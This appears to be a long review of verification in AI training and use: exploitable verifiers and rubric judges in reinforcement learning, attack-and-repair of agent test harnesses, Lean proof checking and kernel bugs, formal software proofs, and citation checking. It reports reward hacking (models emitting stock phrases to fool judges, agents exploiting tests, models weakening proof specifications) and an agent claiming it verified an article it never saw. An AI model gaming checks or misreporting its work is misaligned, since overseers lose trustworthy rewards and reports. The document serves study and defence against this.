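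A verifier's error rate before training therefore doesn't reliably predict how much harm it will do. Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right value instead of both. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because training pushed every estimate in the same direction. An error can also be much less harmful if it occurs only some of the time. When the verifier accepted answers with the programming word only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it.

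Models can learn to avoid false negatives in a similar way. As an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues made a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

The researchers planted these errors, but ordinary verifiers have exploitable errors too. Zhao and colleagues found that some AI judges often approve an answer that is only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B approved such answers 80.6% of the time, and OpenAI's o1 approved them 6.0% of the time. When they trained a model against a susceptible judge, 94% of the model's outputs became a stock phrase with no answer after it.

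Flawed tests do not always teach a model to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi review, reports an experiment with simple programming tasks whose original tests let some wrong programs through. Training on these tests raised the measured reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate tests was almost the same as after training on better tests. Over 800 training steps, the model did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs that passed. A bug that the tests happen to miss may not give the model a trick it can repeat on other tasks. A trick that fools the tests on every task is more serious, and researchers have found that models that learn such tricks can also misbehave on unrelated tasks.

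### What happens with rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked exploitation while training Qwen2.5-7B with rubrics on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they examined the criteria the judge had just started to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

With the weaker judge, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising, while the reward according to the three stronger models levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the share of wrong new credits stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend, and HealthBench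 scores kept improving.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, counted points that the answers never stated, and accepted related ideas in place of the required ones. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker judge in much the same way.

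Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare a model's answers from before and after medical training with the better judge. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong.

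The three stronger models are an imperfect standard, since Kohli found that models from different companies often make the same errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each setting. But the weaker judge's wrong credits increased in both fields, and the HealthBench results suggest that the decline in quality was real.

### Why the reward does not reveal the problem

A rising reward does not show that a model is getting better at the task. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The true accuracy is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the reward goes up by 30 points but accuracy falls from 45% to 40%. In general, accuracy falls whenever

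p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt,

that is, when the loss from a growing share of wrong answers outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

Moya and colleagues then prove that the training record alone cannot show whether a verifier accepts wrong answers. They compare two worlds with the same verifier. In one, every answer it accepts is right, and in the other, some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the model, its answers and its rewards would develop in the same way in both worlds. A monitoring program with the record but no other information about correctness could not distinguish the two worlds. It also could not be guaranteed to reduce the wrong answers without losing right ones.

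Someone who knows the subject can often spot the problem by reading the answers, but they are adding information from outside the record. Moya and colleagues show that this information does not have to cover every answer. They checked whether some of the accepted answers were actually correct and used the results to adjust training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased right answers. For the method to work, the adjustment must outweigh the verifier's pull towards errors.

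### Checking the verifier before training

Some flaws are easy to find in advance. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tests verifiers by fuzzing, which means automatically generating many unusual inputs to see what breaks. A program produces several kinds of wrong answers and sends each one to both the verifier and a stricter version of it. If the verifier accepts an answer that the stricter version rejects, the verifier may have a flaw, which developers can then examine.

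Ray deliberately built verifiers with common bugs. The maths verifier accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero. The code verifier accepted 55% of wrong programs. This fell to 26% when it stopped treating printed text as proof of a correct result, and to zero when it also ran tests hidden from the model. The zeros apply only to the cases that Ray generated, and the tasks were very simple. Still, fuzzing the verifiers with these cases needed no special hardware, so developers have little reason to skip it.

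A stricter checker can leave more answers unread. Ray also tried two open-source maths checkers, and the one that accepted no wrong answers could read only 76% of the answers, compared with 90% for the other. The stricter one accepted all 40 right answers in that test, but it might have rejected some if they had come in a wider range of formats.

Hidden tests are now common in evaluations of coding agents. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 large software projects that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. For most projects, agents can run visible tests as often as they like, but stricter hidden tests decide the score. This gives agents the feedback a programmer would normally have without revealing everything that counts. An AI-assisted review still found attempts to exploit the tests or the environment in 13.8% of 1,300 runs. Hidden tests offer less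 protection when developers use them as the training reward, because a model can learn from repeated verdicts without seeing the tests.

### Repairing verifiers

Developers can also have one model attack a verifier while another repairs it. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated this for agents that work at the command line. They first moved the verifier to a separate environment and copied over only the files the agent was supposed to produce, so the agent could not tamper with the grading. An attacking model then read the verifier's code and tried to earn the reward without doing the task. When it succeeded, a fixing model proposed a repair. The system kept the repair only if known good solutions still passed, a model starting afresh could still solve the task, and a review found that the repair had not weakened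 the checks.

A weaker model can make a verifier considerably harder for a stronger one to fool. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna to fix verifiers and stronger models to test the result. On 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, attacks by Claude Opus 5 initially succeeded 69.9% of the time. Moving the verifier reduced this to 30.1%, and the repairs reduced it to 12.1%. The share of honest attempts that passed fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%.

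But when Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, it still succeeded 63.1% of the time after the repairs, down from 99.3%. A model in training usually can't read that code, but it receives a great many verdicts and may learn from them what the verifier accepts. The 12.1% figure could therefore be too optimistic for training. Zeng and colleagues also found that repeated rounds of attack and repair worked better than a single repair based on many attacks, because fixing one flaw often left others open.

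Repairs to flawed tests also need checking. In one of Rajan's runs, an AI judge counted seven of eight exploitable tasks as fixed by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later ran each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, and kept it only if the results differed. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B.

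### Stronger judges and trusted checks

Replacing the verifier with a more accurate one often helps less than expected. xVerify, an AI judge that is far more accurate than a common rule-based checker, improved the trained model by only 0.8 percentage points when it supplied the reward. An option that takes less compute is to have a small model review only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% slower. The small gains make sense if the errors these judges remove are mostly false negatives, which tend to slow learning rather than misdirect it.

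Removing exploitable errors can matter much more. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), also in their review, describes training a judge on phrases known to fool it. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found no defence shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

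*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so verifiers have to develop along with them. The repeated repairs to Terminal Bench support this. Li and colleagues warn, however, that a judge that changes with the model stops being an outside signal. A verifier can change and still be an outside signal if each change has to pass a check that does not depend on the model in training, such as a reference fix or a set of solutions already known to be good.

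Developers can occasionally use a trusted verifier that is too expensive to use all the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated a flawed verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten rescued most runs that would have levelled off too low. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to give right answers alongside it, so accuracy might fall again if the trusted checks stopped.

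## What a proof checker establishes

A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so mathematics shows what happens when a verifier is close to perfect. AI systems now write checked proofs that are millions of lines long without accumulating reasoning errors. The main remaining risk is that the proved statement differs from the one people intended.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI models write mathematics as code for a computer to check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) calls it the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

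A formal proof has three parts, which a very small theorem can illustrate:

- Definition: a whole number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k.
- Statement: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
- Proof: write a = 2k and b = 2m. Then a + b = 2(k + m), so k + m is the number that the definition requires.

A small program called the kernel checks the proof. In Lean, a statement is a type, like "number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is a value of that type. A proof that a + b is even consists of a whole number and a proof that doubling it gives a + b. If a = 2k and b = 2m, that number is k + m. The kernel checks that each part has the right type. If the author supplied k + m + 1 instead, doubling it would give a number 2 too large, and the kernel would reject the proof.

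Authors rarely write out every step of a proof. They use commands that search for the missing steps, or they have a language model write the whole proof. These tools can be unreliable without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the kernel is kept small so that people can audit it, and that nobody has to trust the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof.

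Lean allows authors to leave out a step. The keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and an author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that "sorry" adds. Mathlib needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list is a reason to inspect the proof.

### Seventeen million lines

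On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

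This is the clearest case so far of a very long AI-written argument in which errors did not compound. If an author made one fatal mistake per million lines and nobody caught any of them, the chance of getting through 17 million lines without a mistake would be about 1 in 24 million by the p^t formula. The formula doesn't apply to a Lean proof because the kernel checks every inference, so c, the share of errors that the verifier catches, is almost exactly 1. Claude may have made any number of mistakes along the way, but none could stay in the finished proof and invalidate later steps, so the proof's length alone is no reason to doubt it.

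*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks run on the proof, which has 175,187 files and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several kernels written separately from the official one accepted it. The fastest, con-leche, checked all 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes, using 64 processor threads. Older versions of two kernels could not process the proof because they did not support one construction in it, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it.

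### Four questions about a checked proof

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published a guide to judging such claims, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. He wrote it in response to OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. OpenAI's models had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Buzzard lists four questions that people should answer before they accept a theorem because of its Lean code. *ProofVMM* (2026), a paper on auditing Lean proofs, treats these questions as the consensus criteria.

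Buzzard starts with whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Buzzard gives this version, which Lean accepts as a well-formed statement:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Buzzard's version is false, though it looks right. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0. The real theorem requires a, b and c to be positive. The kernel would reject any proof of Buzzard's version, but it cannot check whether the statement is the one the author meant.

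Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code neither states nor proves the paper's main result. One of the 38 is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw a paper with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

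Buzzard then asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling AI-written code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, is also wise because the code could in theory delete files.

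The third question is whether the theorem the code proves is the one people checked. In millions of lines of code, one file could contain the correct statement while the proof establishes a slightly different statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement.

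The last question is whether the proof is valid. People can test this by exporting the proof and checking it with other kernels. The exported file contains only the proof, so malicious code in the original files cannot interfere with the check.

Buzzard notes that nobody had systematically answered these questions for OpenAI's release, but sees no reason to expect the results to fail. Three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

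### Wrong statements that are easy to prove

People eventually notice a false statement like Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, because nobody can prove it. A statement that is true but not the intended one is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to repair Buzzard's version by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0, but types "less than" by mistake. No natural number is less than 0, so the condition is never met and Lean will accept a very short proof of a statement with no content. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean statements, including conditions that nothing can satisfy.

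Careful people make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had received 511 corrections to its 3,604 statements by October 2026.

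Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three layers of verification. The first is whether the proof follows from the rules, which the kernel checks. The second is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, which takes an expert to judge. The third is whether the result is new and important, which a research community decides over time. Kallel and El Louadi argue that checking the first layer with almost no effort does not remove the work in the other two. A mathematician who read a proof line by line would also notice if the theorem made no sense, and automatic checking removes that opportunity.

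An OpenAI release from August 2026 contained ten results with complete Lean proofs. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. Because Lean checks the proofs, people only have to read the statements, which greatly reduces the reading. But the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of using Mathlib's, and an expert has to compare each of these with the standard meaning. According to the release's records, AI agents had reviewed the statements, though this does not rule out that a person had too.

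One of the ten results, a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes, was soon disputed. A critic said that the groups in OpenAI's construction lacked a property that the conjecture requires. An OpenAI mathematician rejected this, and others found an apparent mistake in the criticism, but the dispute was continuing four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi take no side, but they point out that the Lean statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the objection is hard to sustain, because the kernel has checked that the groups have the property. An expert would do better to examine the other definitions. For example, the statement defines another required property, property (T), using a restricted class of objects, and someone has to judge whether the restriction matters.

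Kallel and El Louadi believe that software can never take over the second layer. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version. This is a good argument that people must make the final judgement, but software can still do much of the searching for errors. The models that audited the *Annals* statements found errors that human authors and reviewers had missed, and people then only had to confirm them.

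### A correct theorem with a different written proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof is valid, but the user's proof is still wrong.

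Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. At one point, OpenAI's paper bounds a function's derivatives using up to four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean theorem uses five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the method of proving it differ.

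Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that Lean has not checked the written proof, though they do not say that the written proof is wrong. This matters for compounding errors because mathematicians often reuse a paper's intermediate results. Someone who reused the four-derivative bound would be relying on a result that the cited Lean theorem does not establish. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) likewise treats the manuscript and the Lean proof as separate evidence on different questions.

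This happens because AI systems usually translate a proof by revising the Lean version until it compiles, and nothing in that process rewards keeping the original argument. If the original contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is generally harder than the halting problem, but that result concerns the worst case, and many particular comparisons are much easier. When the researchers pointed GPT-6 Astra to the two suspect passages, it identified each mismatch in just over three minutes.

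### Can the kernel be wrong?

A kernel could accept a false proof if its logic were inconsistent or its code had a bug. Lean's logic is a type theory, and Hales offers reassurance about it to mathematicians used to set theory, the usual foundation of their subject. In 1997, Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory into this kind of type theory, and a version of the type theory back into set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore also be a contradiction in that extended set theory, where few mathematicians expect to find one.

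Bugs in the code are a more practical concern. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with help from AI, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), when the kernel processed one complicated kind of definition, it dropped certain parts without checking them. An invalid expression in those parts could then lead to a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after someone reported the bug.

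The false proof had also passed nanoda, a kernel written by a different programmer in another language. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, and one expression in the false proof got past both kernels. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that systems like Lean put too much into their kernels. He also knows of no case where an independent checker caught a false proof that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura replies that separate kernels still help, since getting a false proof past these two took two different bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. But separate programs are not always independent. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its programmer had copied that part of the design.

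People writing ordinary proofs would probably never have hit this bug, because Lean's normal interface catches the invalid expression before it reaches the kernel. An AI system searching for anything the kernel will accept is more likely to find it. Exploitable errors like this can ruin training when developers use a verifier's verdicts as rewards.

The repair did more than fix the one bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the kernels are not completely independent of one another. A bug in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could also make it go wrong.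 To guard against this, the developers translated it into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method.

Software around the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean handled pieces of text, which made a nonsensical short proof of the theorem look as if it had been checked. Lean 4.33.1, the version in which Sutherland compiled the Riemann hypothesis proof, had this bug. The bug does not weaken the certification of that proof, because several other kernels checked the exported proof separately.

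### Proofs about software

Programs can have formal proofs too, and unlike tests, these can cover every input. In October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Anthropic and its partner Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that finds bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude's proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The work also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

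EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 of the small programs that OSS-Fuzz uses to run library code. The proofs show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could never cover all of these inputs, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 of them. The proofs do not cover larger inputs or library code that these programs never run.

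They also describe a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Most real servers and PCs use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published proof to cover the whole run of an ordinary Linux program on x86. Like Anthropic's proofs, it deals with compiled machine code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler having translated the program correctly.

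A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. For example, a login system might accept every password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these errors logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. It notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out, someone has to write down what the program is supposed to do.

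Leaving out one line of that specification can make a proof nearly worthless. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a program that looks for a value in a list and returns its position, or the length of the list if the value is missing. The specification has three conditions:

- The result is between 0 and the length of the list.
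- If the result is less than the length, the value is at that position.
- The value does not appear anywhere before that position.

Without the third condition, a program could meet the specification by always returning the list's length, the result that signals a missing value. A verifier would certify that program for every possible list.

Training can reward models for exploiting such gaps. Ma and colleagues trained models to write programs with proofs, using a verifier to determine the reward. A model could try to earn the reward by weakening the program's guarantees, excluding difficult inputs, or adding an assumption in place of a proof. They therefore fixed the specification in advance and rejected any answer that changed it. An incomplete proof that avoided these tricks always scored higher than a complete one that used them. On one set of programming tasks, the share of programs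 that passed the verifier rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

On a second set, based on real bug reports, it rose from 56.3% to 100%. These proofs covered a simplified model of each project's code. When the agents also had to fix the real code, their fixes passed the project's own tests for 72.5% of the bug reports. Freezing the specification prevents an AI model from changing it but cannot make up for anything the specification leaves out.

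Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see the same limit in commercial work. They cite an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software tools in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not yet a way to establish that the code is correct. If the AI also writes the formal description of the code and makes a mistake in it, the proof may not apply to the real program.

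### How much people still have to read

For the largest proofs, almost all the doubt that remains after checking is about the statement and its definitions. People have to read these themselves, and the amount of reading varies enormously.

| Formal statement | What people have to read |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | One line that was already in Mathlib |
| OpenAI's Connes counterexample | 223 lines, with 22 new definitions |
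| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (stated but not proved) | More than 10,000 lines |

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the easier cases because experts had already checked its statement and the definitions behind it. The line means that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

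The classification of finite simple groups, which lists every basic building block of finite groups, was much less settled at the time of Buzzard's post. The company Axiom Math had announced a checked proof, but its definitions were in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the theorem was stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, because a wrong definition could easily leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

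Authors can make a formal proof easier to audit. *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) proves that a certain kind of algorithm needs at least 22 multiplications. The researchers wrote all the definitions and main statements before any of the proofs, so nobody could adjust a definition to rescue a proof. They also tell an auditor which files to read. The rest of the audit is automatic and consists of compiling the code, confirming that it uses only the standard axioms, and running it through an independent kernel.

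Finding someone to do the reading may be harder. Few people are both specialists in the relevant mathematics and fluent in Lean, and OpenAI can release results much faster than these specialists can audit them. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that journals name and credit the person who checks the statement, and that authors use Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist. Once experts have checked a definition in Mathlib, later proofs can use it without another audit, so there should be less to read in fields that Mathlib covers well. Software will probably benefit less, because much of what a program should do is specific to that program.

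## Retrieved documents as evidence

Like people, AI models with a search tool can look up facts that a proof checker can't verify, such as a date, a court ruling or the side effects of a drug. How useful the results are depends on what the documents contain and where they came from.

### How a document check works

A typical checking system splits an answer into separate claims, searches for passages about each one, judges whether the passages support it, and revises or withholds any claim that fails. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used the first three steps to grade models' answers to hard questions about law, research and medicine. For each claim, its checker runs up to five rounds of searches, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and gives a judge model the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.

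Each step can go wrong. A claim can lose its meaning outside its context. Fan and colleagues therefore graded answers about code as a whole, because a web search for a function defined in the answer itself would find nothing. The search can also miss the right page or return only a snippet, in which case the checker may reject a true claim because the evidence is further down the page. The judge can misread what it finds. The *HalluHard* judge agreed with people 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

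A correct verdict doesn't help if the model ignores it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5 nano a tool that detects bad links. The model kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, over as many as 14 rounds of correction. Withholding claims when a search finds no support can also remove true ones, because the evidence may be somewhere the system did not look.

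### Existence, support and truth

People often treat three questions about a citation as one: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. Retrieval can answer at most the first two. If a model accurately quotes a newspaper's wrong casualty figure, the citation passes both checks even though the figure is wrong.

Whether a cited page exists is the easiest thing to check. Rao and colleagues tested links from ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025, and found that 5–18% did not open. For 3–13% of all links, the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, also had no record of the page, so the model had probably invented the address, though some real pages are never archived. When GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a tool to test their own links, fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers were broken. The tool could not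 classify another 10–20%, often because a site blocked it or required payment.

Models often cite working, relevant pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 11 Claude, GPT and Gemini models on research questions. At least 94% of each model's links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the cited claims. The support figures may be somewhat too low, because the method assigns a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, and the model may not have meant the source to cover all of them.

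*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports a similar problem in biomedical research. Of 4,649 real citations from three open-weight models, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%.

More searching can make citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues let two models make between 2 and 150 tool calls per question. As the number rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. More than 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages at every setting, so a reader who only clicked on them would not notice the decline.

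An agent may also cite a page it has barely seen. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe an agent that tried to open an article listing works of art but received only a fragment of the introduction, with none of the entries. It still placed a work at number 17, claimed "The article states it directly", and added a gallery number that the fragment did not contain. The benchmark accepted the answer. Luo and colleagues classify this as an unearned pass but not as reward hacking, because they found no evidence that the agent was exploiting a known weakness in the grading. Even if the work was number 17, the agent had reported a check it could not have made, and anyone who trusted that report would have had no reason to check the article.

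### How much search helps

Search removes many errors, but a large share remain. On *HalluHard*, it lowered the average error rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. The table shows the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions.

| Model | Wrong or missing source | Claim not supported by source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
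| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Opus 4.5 made slightly more errors with search on coding questions, as did GPT-5.2 on legal ones. The questions are deliberately difficult, and the models date from late 2025. Newer models would probably do better, since Fan and colleagues found that more capable models make fewer of these errors. But the benefit of search may shrink as models improve. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on finding and correcting false statements. All of them benefited from search, but the strongest gained little.

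The errors that remain can carry over into later turns. In *HalluHard*'s three-turn conversations, each model repeated between 3% and 20% of its wrong references from the first turn.

### Checking each step against the evidence

A system can stop some errors from compounding by checking each step before the model builds on it. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) did this for questions that require facts from several passages, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The model writes one step at a time, each stating a single relation, such as who directed the film. A separate verifier model compares each step with the passages. If they do not support it, the verifier explains the problem and suggests a correction, and the model tries again.

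Having a separate verifier check the models' steps raised average accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6% across 3,000 questions and five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. When the models checked their own steps, accuracy fell to 75.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the separate verifier because it had been trained on 11,500 examples of the task. Stronger models gained less. GPT-5.4 mini, for instance, improved from 86.7% to 90.0% on a smaller set of questions.

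The main test was also easier than ordinary research, since every question came with ten passages that included the necessary evidence. Kwon and colleagues then removed one of the necessary passages. Average accuracy was 44.9% with the incomplete evidence but reached 85.8% when the verifier could report that something was missing and write a search query for it.

### When models wrote the documents

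A retrieved page is an outside check only if it contains something the model did not supply. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions. The detector classified 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. Such detectors make mistakes, and the share may differ for other topics, since most of the questions were requests to compare things like products or restaurants.

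Simulations show what can happen when a model retrieves its own work. In the largest experiment, GPT-5.2 used web pages to answer 742 questions, such as who the best streamers are, ten times each. A model turned one of the ten answers into an article and added it to the pages available for the next round. All ten answers named the same people or products for 7% of the questions at the start and 74% after up to 30 rounds. This increase did not occur in control runs without the new articles.

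Models favour pages based on their own answers. Early in one simulation, the model cited such pages 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. The model's own pages tended to answer the question more directly, but a large gap remained among pages of similar quality. This loop, in which a model cites pages based on its own earlier answers, resembles model collapse but involves no retraining. The simulations measured loss of variety but did not measure loss of accuracy, and they added no new human writing as they ran. They show a risk, and Druck and Smith do not claim that it has already happened on the real web.

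In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 queries and gradually added 20 AI-written pages that combined material from the original ten. By the end, two-thirds of the pages were AI-written, as were about 80% of the top ten search results. Answer accuracy stayed at around 68–70%, so monitoring it would not have revealed that most of the results were now reworkings of the same ten pages. If one of those ten pages contained an error, several AI-written pages could repeat it and appear to confirm it.

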